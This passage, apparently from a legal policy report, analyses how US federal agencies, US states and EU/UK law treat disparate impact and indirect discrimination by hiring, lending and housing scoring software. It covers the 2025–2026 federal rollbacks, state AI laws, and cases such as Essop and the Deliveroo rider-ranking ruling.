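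The Office's reading would leave some liability for software (third row). Developers can often find another version of a model that performs equally well with a smaller disparity, just as mapmakers can generate large numbers of maps. A plaintiff with access to the data might therefore meet the Office's test more easily against a model than against a written exam. But a company's refusal to adopt such a version is weak evidence of intent, because the company may distrust the plaintiff's expert or not want to change a working system. Under the 1991 Act, its motive would not matter.

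A school admissions case may affect what the company can safely do about its disparity. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge from parents in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Four selective schools there require higher test scores from pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated. The parents say the county chose this neutral rule to admit more Black and Latino pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils still did better than the applicant pool as a whole. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm when it claims that a neutral policy targeted it.

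Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could affect the doctrine in employment, although it is not about Title VII. Suppose a public employer replaced the same screener with one that passes 1,950 white applicants (39%) and 400 Black applicants (32%). White applicants would still do better than the overall pass rate of 37.6%, so under the lower courts' approach they could not show harm as a group. If the Supreme Court instead compares the new policy with the old one, the drop from 2,000 to 1,950 white applicants passing might be enough to let a lawsuit go forward. Employers would then face more legal risk when they fix a disparity, and the Office's claim that the law pushes them towards unconstitutional choices would be easier to defend.

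## Where does the law still apply in the United States?

As of December 2026, a job applicant rejected by a scoring tool can still sue under Title VII without proving intent to discriminate, and a tenant can do the same under the Fair Housing Act. Neither can expect the federal government to take up the case. Congress has not changed the disparate impact provisions of either statute, but since April 2025 the agencies that enforce them have been dropping investigations and withdrawing their own rules.

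In Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts as far as possible, according to Harrold in *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. Such an order binds only the executive branch. The president can tell an agency which cases to drop and which regulations to start repealing, but he cannot repeal section 703(k) or stop a rejected applicant from suing. The order's effect on a claim therefore depends on whether the claim rests on a statute or only on a regulation.

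| Field | Statute | Regulation | Federal agencies | Private suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII covers unequal effects | Uniform Guidelines remain; the EEOC plans to rescind them | The EEOC closes impact charges | Yes |
| Credit | Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers effects | No effects test since 21 July 2026 | The CFPB looks for intent | Doubtful, except for mortgages |
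| Housing | Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects | 2023 rule remains; the housing department proposes to remove it | Priority to intentional discrimination | Yes |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI bans only intentional discrimination | Justice, Transportation and Education have repealed their effects rules | Those departments can act only on intent | No, since *Sandoval* |

### Employment

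A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close, by the end of the month, every pending charge that rested only on disparate impact. Closing a charge does not clear the employer. The worker gets a notice of the right to sue and usually has 90 days to file a lawsuit.

The worker loses an investigator who can demand the employer's records. That loss matters more when the employer screens applicants with software than when it requires a diploma, because an applicant can't see the software's selection rates. Since disparate impact plaintiffs cannot recover damages, few lawyers will take one person's case. Large group cases such as *Mobley v. Workday* are more likely to survive the change.

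The EEOC is also withdrawing its advice to employers. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July it had rescinded the affirmative action guidelines that Bent cited in defence of race-aware design.

The Uniform Guidelines are changing more slowly, because the EEOC is dismantling them in two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes both. One part is the guidance on adverse impact and validation, which the EEOC planned to rescind by a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, without asking for public comment. Law360 reported that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review in October. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the four-fifths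 rule and the validation standards formally remain in place.

The Guidelines also require employers to keep validation documents and records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC has to propose repealing this requirement and take comments before it can do so. The repeal has attracted less attention than the loss of the four-fifths rule, but it could do more harm to claims against software. A court can calculate a ratio without the Guidelines, but it needs the employer's records of who applied. Without those records, the plaintiff would have to estimate race from names and addresses.

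Rescinding the validation standards would remove the method employers have long used to prove that a practice is job related, but the statute would still require them to prove it. Whether courts would keep following the standards anyway is an open question, according to National Law Review. They have some reason to, since *Albemarle* relied on an earlier version of the EEOC's guidelines and is still binding. An employer that stopped validating its tools would be taking a real risk.

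The four agencies that jointly issued the Guidelines may also end up in different positions. The EEOC says its rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret them. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, succeeded the Civil Service Commission, which signed the Guidelines in 1978. It has already removed references to them from its hiring regulations, citing the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion.

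Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 employees have had to tell the EEOC each year how many people of each race and sex work in each job category. On 21 July 2026, the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). The comment period closed on 24 August, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule.

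These reports count employees rather than applicants, so the EEOC could not tell from them what a screening tool did, but they helped it decide where to investigate. The agency's reasoning for the proposal may matter more than the reports. It argues that the reports force employers to classify people by race, and that collecting them from every large employer, without any allegation of discrimination, is too broad to satisfy strict scrutiny. It would still request such data when investigating a particular charge.

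If a court accepted that argument, other rules that require companies to count people by race would be at risk, including New York City's bias audits. The argument is hard to reconcile with Justice Kennedy's view in 2007 that tracking performance by race is unlikely to need special justification. Counting past hires does not determine who is hired next, but the EEOC responds that the count itself may encourage employers to discriminate. That is an empirical claim about how employers behave.

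### Credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone furthest in rejecting disparate impact. Its Regulation B used to state that Congress intended an effects test to apply to credit. According to the Bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, it issued a final rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July.

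By then the Bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or bringing cases, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has also removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations. Lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues that examinations made them look for less discriminatory models, a pressure that has now largely gone at the federal level.

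Two other changes make disparities harder to find or correct. The same rule bars lenders from using race, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to extend credit to disadvantaged groups. A second rule, issued on 1 May, cut the data that lenders must report on small business loans. It dropped pricing and reasons for denial, which researchers would need to tell whether similar firms got different terms.

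Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, which the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor found noteworthy because they had almost two months before the rule took effect. The last brief in that case is due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer writes that they are trying to restore both the effects test and a ban on discouraging people from applying, which had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities.

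Both cases depend on the wording of the credit statute. When the Supreme Court recognised impact claims for age and housing, it relied on phrases about results. The age statute forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them, and the housing statute forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit statute forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race, sex or another trait, and has no such phrase. Consumer Finance Monitor says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well hold that the statute creates no impact liability. The Bureau has the better argument on the text alone, but history supports the challengers, because the regulation recognised the effects test for decades and lower courts accepted impact claims.

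A borrower can sue without waiting for these cases to end. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so a borrower can still argue that the Act covers unequal effects. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender sued over a loan it refused in August 2026 would raise that defence, which might still succeed even if the challengers won.

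The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing-related credit, as well as sales and rentals. Suppose a bank uses the same scoring model for mortgages and car loans, and it rejects Black applicants at twice the white rate for both. The mortgage applicants can bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, which the Supreme Court has recognised, but the car loan applicants have only the disputed credit statute and whatever their state provides.

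### Housing and federally funded programmes

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has issued three final rules on disparate impact since 2013. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld the latest, from 2023, in September of that year, and the challengers appealed. In December 2025, HUD told the appeals court that it planned to reconsider the rule and had sent the White House a draft replacement in August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026).

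On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) published a proposal, open to comment, to delete its disparate impact rules instead of writing a fourth version. No final rule seems to have followed by early December, but the department has already changed its enforcement. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD now gives priority to intentional discrimination and has revoked earlier guidance.

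If the department deletes its rules, a tenant could still sue a screening company, as Mary Louis sued SafeRent, because the claim comes from the statute as the Supreme Court read it in *Inclusive Communities*. But there would no longer be an official answer to questions the Court left open, such as whether a defendant may reject an alternative because it costs somewhat more. Judges would decide those questions case by case, and a national vendor could face different answers in different parts of the country.

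Under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, disparate impact claims rest on regulations alone. *Sandoval* left enforcement of these rules to the agencies, and three departments have since repealed theirs, beginning with Justice in December 2025. Suppose a state agency uses a grant from one of these departments to buy software that ranks applicants for a service, and the software ranks Black applicants lower for no good reason. Before the repeal, the department could have investigated the effect and eventually cut off the money. Now it needs evidence of intent. The applicants cannot sue over the effect under Title VI either, because of *Sandoval*.

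### What the states require

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Legislatures and agencies in some of these states have added laws and rules for them to enforce. Some states make a company liable for the unequal results of its software, while others mainly require it to disclose what the software does.

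Disparate impact law still applies at the state level in New York and New Jersey. In December 2025, New York wrote disparate impact into its Human Rights Law for employment, so state claims no longer depend on judges borrowing a federal doctrine that might be narrowed. The same month, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed rules covering employment, housing and lending. Under those rules, anyone using a practice with an unequal effect must show that it is necessary to a substantial and legitimate interest, and can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. The agency had already warned in January 2025 guidance that a company is not excused because someone else built its tool.

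Since January 2026, Illinois law has specifically barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these decisions. The provision does not state a business necessity defence, so courts will have to decide whether the usual one applies.

Illinois also forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait. Gillis criticised this kind of restriction on inputs, which can have limited effect. In the earlier example of biased ratings, dropping postcode from the model left most of the gap in place. The ban on discriminatory effects would still apply to the remaining gap.

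California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, cover vendors in more detail. They define an employer's agent to include a company that uses an automated system to perform a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants. The claims against Workday survived on a similar theory. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, which would help a plaintiff who was rejected by a version the vendor has since replaced.

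The California rules make bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, including how recent the testing was, its results and the employer's response, but they do not require it. A company that relies on its tests may find it harder to keep them secret, as Workday has done, because a defendant generally cannot show a court the favourable parts of a privileged study and withhold the rest.

A 2026 Connecticut law bars employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by pointing out that an automated tool made the decision. It also phases in duties to tell applicants about such tools.

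Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discriminatory results, and to assess their systems' effects. Legislators postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that drops the duty to prevent discriminatory results. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, concentrates on telling people when a system materially influences an important decision about them, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review. Rejected applicants in Colorado will learn more than those in most other states. The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

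A vendor that sells one product everywhere may design it to meet the strictest of these states' laws, since keeping a separate model for each state is expensive. This works better for record-keeping than for liability, because a vendor can keep every customer's data for four years, but a model that passes New Jersey's test for one employer's applicants may fail it for another's.

### Can the federal government override state law?

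In the April 2025 order, the president also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability. The existing civil rights statutes offer little support for overriding them. Title VII displaces a state law only if the state requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. The credit statute goes further and bars the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from finding a state law inconsistent with it if the state law gives applicants greater protection. The Bureau therefore left New Jersey's effects test in place when it removed the test from its own regulation.

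A second executive order, in December 2025, targeted state regulation of artificial intelligence and cited Colorado's law as an example. The president created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from those with laws the administration considers burdensome. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires a company to alter a model's truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception. On that theory, a lender that adjusts an accurate model to narrow a racial gap would be deceiving someone. The theory is weak for a credit score that only the lender sees, because borrowers are not misled by a prediction they never see.

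The federal government can override a state statute only through an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so a president cannot cancel one by order. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Litigation is the more serious threat. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's original law, arguing that it violated equal protection because liability for unequal effects pushes companies into deciding by race. Colorado replaced the law the following month. Opponents could make the same argument against New York's and New Jersey's rules, which also impose liability for unequal effects.

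### Unfair-practices law as a substitute

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest Operations for $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which, according to the state, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Two graduates with the same income and payment record could get different terms because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. Another rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test and supervise its models. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the state's theory.

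The attorney general relied partly on the state's consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. Every state has a similar law, based to varying degrees on the Federal Trade Commission Act, and some lawyers see these laws as a replacement for disparate impact law in lending. *Algorithmic UDAP* is the first attempt to work out in technical terms how the two kinds of law would apply to the same model.

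Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

None of these mentions a protected group, so an unfairness claim could cover people whom a model scores lower because of their web browser, a group that discrimination law does not protect. There is also no equivalent of the business necessity defense, so a lender can't end the case by showing that its score predicts default. The lender could argue that rejected applicants should have gone elsewhere, but applicants can't change their race to avoid discrimination, and they can hardly shop around for a better model if they don't know what a model relies on.

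It is unclear how large an injury must be to count as "substantial." *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis et al.) trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public data sets and marked which would face scrutiny under different readings of the law. On German credit data, the starting model had a gap of between 10 and 15 percentage points in approval rates between men and women. If disparate impact law applied from 10 points and "substantial injury" began at 15, this model would face scrutiny only under disparate impact law. The paper chose both thresholds for illustration. It also notes that the order could reverse, since a gap too small to count as practically significant might still do substantial injury to a few people.

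The two doctrines differ most on the third condition, the balance of harm against benefit. The earlier lender's alternative model approves 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white applicants, and in one version it reduces the lender's profit by $46,000. If everyone the lender rejects pays $800 more for a loan elsewhere, keeping the current model costs the Black applicants $96,000 and saves the white applicants $64,000, a net injury of $32,000. The current model is not unfair if the $46,000 counts as a benefit to consumers, perhaps because the lender uses it to cut rates, but it may well be unfair if the $46,000 is only profit.

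A court hearing a disparate impact claim would ask whether the alternative met the lender's needs with a smaller gap. It would not weigh one group's losses against the other's gains, as in the example. Unfairness law could also be much more lenient toward lenders than it appears in the example. If a court counted all the savings from automated lending as the benefit, instead of the difference between two models, almost any model would pass.

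The ban on deception might also apply to a vendor that advertises a screening tool as free of bias without having tested it. That claim could mislead the employers and landlords who rely on it, regardless of the tool's actual effects.

Federal agencies tried the unfairness theory only briefly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it against discrimination in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers. One commissioner objected that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination statute. In March 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced a change to its examination manual to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. A federal court threw out the change in 2023, and the Bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the FTC also renounced disparate impact cases in August 2026, saying that they exceed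 its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

Only the state laws remain, and they vary in strength. Consumers can sue in every state, often with their legal fees paid if they win. But seven states exempt most lenders and creditors, and 21 exempt insurers. Two states make consumers who lose pay the other side's legal fees, and Mississippi has added so many conditions that private suits there are barely possible. Because these laws protect consumers, a borrower may be able to use one, but a job applicant rejected by a résumé screener usually cannot.

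## How does European law treat the same problem?

In the European Union and Britain, an applicant disadvantaged by a scoring tool can claim indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. The claim rests on the EU's equality directives, which each member state must write into its own law, or on the UK's Equality Act 2010, which Britain kept when it left the EU.

### Who has to prove what

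The EU's 2000 directive on race contains the definition of indirect discrimination that its later equality directives adopted. The claimant must identify an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act, quoted in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (Employment Cases Update), uses nearly the same test but also requires that the practice disadvantage the claimant personally.

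| | Title VII | EU directives and Equality Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | Plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes it | Claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination; defendant must then disprove it |
| Justification | Employer proves the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Defendant proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means |
| Alternatives | Plaintiff proves that one exists and the employer refuses it | Part of necessity, which the defendant must prove |
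| Balance of interests | Not a separate requirement | The harm must be in proportion to the aim |

For software, the most important difference concerns alternatives. The lender in the earlier example could have used another model that approved 120 more Black applicants and earned $10,800 more. An American plaintiff would have to find that model, whereas a European lender would have to show that its current model is necessary, which is difficult if it never looked for another. Kelly-Lyth (2023) concludes in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that an employer should use a less biased algorithm if one is equally accurate and reasonably available. The duty to search for alternatives that some American scholars propose therefore fits European law more easily than Title VII.

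Kelly-Lyth adds that saving money is unlikely to be a sufficient aim by itself. In the version of the example where the alternative model costs the lender $46,000 in profit, the lender would need a reason beyond that loss to reject the model.

The claimant may still need to suggest less discriminatory alternatives, as the case of Mr Naeem, an imam employed by the British prison service, shows. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and Muslim chaplains had no salaried jobs before 2002. In 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The prison service was shortening the pay scale, but a government pay freeze had interrupted the change. An appeal tribunal suggested faster remedies, such as backdating Naeem's service. The UK Supreme Court agreed that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that someone suggests. But Naeem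 lost because the first tribunal had not fully explored them and the Court held that it was too late to do so on appeal.

### Essop and the unexplained gap

The Supreme Court decided Naeem's case in 2017 together with *Essop v Home Office*, which is more useful to people challenging a model they can't explain. The Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. A firm of psychologists found that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Gaps like these would occur by chance about one time in a thousand, and nobody knew what caused them.

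The Home Office argued that the 49 claimants had to prove why the test disadvantaged their group, and that each of them had failed it for that same reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Lady Hale held that the law requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, not an explanation of the link. She noted that women have lower chess grades than men on average, and that there is no accepted explanation. A job that required a high grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

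The Home Office also worried about undeserving claimants. Hale answered that an employer can show a particular person failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test. The Court sent the claims back to the employment tribunal without deciding whether the test was justified.

On this reasoning, a claimant can challenge a résumé screener's score by comparing results, without identifying the feature that caused the difference. But the claimant still needs those results, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a rejected applicant has no right to an employer's data on other people. If the employer refuses to disclose any information, however, a court may treat that refusal as a reason to make the employer disprove discrimination.

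### Statistics without a threshold

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviews how European courts measure disadvantage. The Court of Justice usually relies on phrases such as "considerably more" and seldom gives a number. It found the disparity sufficient in one case where women made up 80% of the people affected, and in two others where they made up about 87%. One of the Court's official advisers thought 60% would probably be too low.

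These percentages give the make-up of the disadvantaged group and can be misleading. The résumé screener in an earlier example passed 180 of 600 men and 88 of 400 women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.73. It rejected 420 men and 312 women, so women made up only 43% of the people it rejected. A court that looked for a rejected group that was 80% women, or even majority women, would miss the disparity.

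The Court described a better method in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a requirement with the same proportions for women. The case concerned a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, and the Court thought the difference too small. In a national workforce, that gap would be far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance, so significance alone is unlikely to satisfy this court. But the Court also said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time, which might help a claimant who has several years of a system's records.

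The statistics must also cover the same people as the challenged rule. The Court rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. By the same logic, a claimant who challenges one employer's screener needs figures on that employer's applicants, not the vendor's worldwide totals.

Claimants do not need statistics if the disadvantage is obvious. Germany once gave some job applicants preference if they had done military service, which was compulsory only for men. The Court accepted without statistics that this disadvantaged women.

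### Why the test resists automation

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law cannot provide the number that developers would like to build into their software, because judges have to decide in each case which group suffers, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. They call this approach "contextual equality" and want to keep it. A company that chose its own metric and cutoff would be making decisions that belong to a court.

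They also see a weakness in the approach's reliance on people noticing unfair treatment. People can guess that a minimum height excludes more women than men, but they can't guess whom a model with hundreds of features will disadvantage.

American courts have some of this flexibility too, although Wachter and colleagues contrast it with the American four-fifths rule. That rule of thumb doesn't bind judges, who also argue about comparison pools and whether a gap is large enough to matter.

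Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, first overall and then within categories that might explain the gap. In the earlier promotion example, women were 54% of the employees the software passed over and 36% of those it recommended. The disparity disappears when senior sales posts and all other posts are examined separately, because the software recommended men and women in the same type of post at the same rate.

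As with any control, a badly chosen category can hide the harm, and Wachter and colleagues leave the interpretation to judges.

### Is accuracy enough?

If courts agree with Philipp Hacker, a law professor, companies will usually be able to justify using an accurate model under European law. Hacker argued in 2018 that making a prediction will often count as a legitimate aim. He thought the company would not have to explain which factors produced a score, and that a model with real predictive power would probably outperform any human alternative.

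Kelly-Lyth answers that accuracy means little if a model has only learned to predict biased managers' decisions. American critics raise the same objection to models trained on managers' ratings. A court could require the employer to explain why the model's features suit the job. It could also decide that an aim such as "culture fit" merely preserves an unequal workforce and is not legitimate. Kelly-Lyth accepts that existing cases may support Hacker's view on explanation, but the legislation does not require courts to follow his approach.

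Hacker's comparison with human decisions is also too narrow. If a developer can train another model that is just as accurate but has a less unequal effect, it doesn't matter that both models outperform people.

### When a proxy is direct discrimination

A claimant can avoid most of this argument by proving direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. An employer can usually defend direct discrimination only by showing that the job genuinely requires a particular trait, although the law allows wider justifications for age discrimination. The claimant does not have to prove a hostile motive.

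In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers have focused too much on indirect discrimination, and that some biased algorithms in common use may discriminate directly. The strongest candidates are algorithms that use a proxy inseparable from a protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Britain's highest court held that this was direct sex discrimination. The Court of Justice reached the same result in *Dekker*, where an employer had refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant.

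In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) derive a two-part test from these cases. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to the trait, and it must use that criterion to treat someone worse. Suppose a model predicts which employees will stay, and a record of maternity pay lowers an employee's score. The record reveals a pregnancy, which satisfies the first part. To check the second, an expert could delete the record and run the model again. If the score rises, the model was using the record.

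The second part matters because data can reveal a trait without causing harm. A photograph reveals skin colour, but a model that checks faces might not use it to disadvantage anyone.

Postcodes are a harder case. In the earlier table, 350 of the 400 employees in the East were Black, so the postcode was a good but inexact guide to race. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), which concerned a Danish requirement for extra identification from some foreign-born customers who wanted a car loan, the Court of Justice held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. If country of birth is too loose a proxy for direct discrimination, a postcode probably is too, and the claimant would have to argue indirect discrimination instead. A model could still combine several loose proxies into a nearly exact one without its developers noticing.

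Wachter and colleagues expect direct discrimination by software to be rare. Weerts and colleagues say they describe only the clearest cases, and they warn developers that a model that passes their test may still discriminate directly.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

A 2020 ruling from Bologna was probably the first in Europe on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021). Three unions had sued the food delivery company Deliveroo over how its Italian riders booked shifts.

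The order of the Bologna court (Tribunale di Bologna) sets out the unions' account. The software scored riders on reliability and participation, using their record over the previous 14 days. Each Monday, the riders with the best scores could book shifts from 11:00, the next group from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00, when fewer shifts were left. Riders lost points if they cancelled less than 24 hours ahead or failed to log in from the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start. A rider who missed a shift to strike therefore lost as many points as one who overslept.

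Deliveroo answered that riders could work without booking and could cancel without penalty until a shift began. It also said that Frank, the algorithm often named in reports of the case, only assigned orders and played no part in the ranking. The company stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020 and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Judge Chiara Zompì disagreed, because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system had been discriminatory.

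The EU directives do not mention strikers or union members. But Italian law protects personal beliefs, and Italy's highest court had ruled that union affiliation counts as one. A 2019 law had also given delivery riders the same protection from discrimination as employees.

Judge Zompì held that penalising riders without considering why they had missed a shift was indirect discrimination, as Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* explains. Some of the best evidence came from Deliveroo's own software. It took no points from riders who had an accident at work or whose app failed, according to *Counterfactual fairness*, a study of the ranking. Deliveroo could therefore technically have allowed for other good reasons but chose not to. The court awarded €50,000 in damages and ordered that the decision be publicised, IOE's *Italy* reports.

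The unions could win this case by explaining how the scoring rule worked. A model that had learned hundreds of weights from past data would be much harder to explain, so claimants would probably need to show a pattern in its results.

### Meta's job advertisements

Campaigners showed such a pattern in a Dutch case against Meta, which owns Facebook. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights group, brought the complaint with the campaign group Global Witness.

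Global Witness had placed advertisements for jobs such as mechanic and preschool teacher and checked who saw them. The algorithm mainly showed women ads for "typically female professions", according to Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Meta failed to disprove discrimination, and the Institute ruled that it should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

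Outsiders can gather this kind of evidence more easily than an employer's selection rates, because an organisation that pays for an advertisement can find out whom it reached. The campaigners also did not have to find a woman who would have become a mechanic if she had seen the right advertisement, because European law can cover a disadvantage that a practice would cause. This also allows organisations to act when individual victims don't know what they missed.

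The Institute held the platform responsible, although other companies do the hiring. Its rulings are not binding, so campaigners would have to go to court to force Meta to change.

### Groups the law does not name

Protection under the directives depends on the trait and the setting. Race and ethnic origin have the widest protection, which covers work, education, welfare, and goods and services. The rules on sex cover work and goods and services, but not education, media content or general advertising. The directives prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation only at work. A lender whose model disadvantages older borrowers therefore does not breach the directives, although many countries' own laws go further.

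A tool that disadvantages immigrants in general may also escape EU law. In *Maniero* (2018), a man with a foreign law degree could not apply for a German scholarship because he had not passed a German state examination. He lost because nothing showed that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others. British law is broader because it counts nationality as part of race and allows a racial group to be made up of several smaller ones.

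Some groups share no protected trait. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. The directives cover only a fixed list of traits, so they would not protect these drivers unless the surcharge fell more heavily on a protected group.

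The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of protected grounds, banning discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, but it rarely applies to private companies. If companies were subject to an open list, the drivers could challenge the surcharge, but the law would be less predictable. An insurer might have to defend every distinction it draws between customers, including harmless ones.

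### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies many hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk. It requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. The Act does not change the test for indirect discrimination.

Developers need to know people's ethnicity, religion or health to test for some biases, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, other data would not work, and they follow safeguards such as deleting it afterwards. Data on sex and age is not under these special restrictions, so developers can test for disparities by sex or age more easily.

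Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit systems, until December 2027 at the latest.
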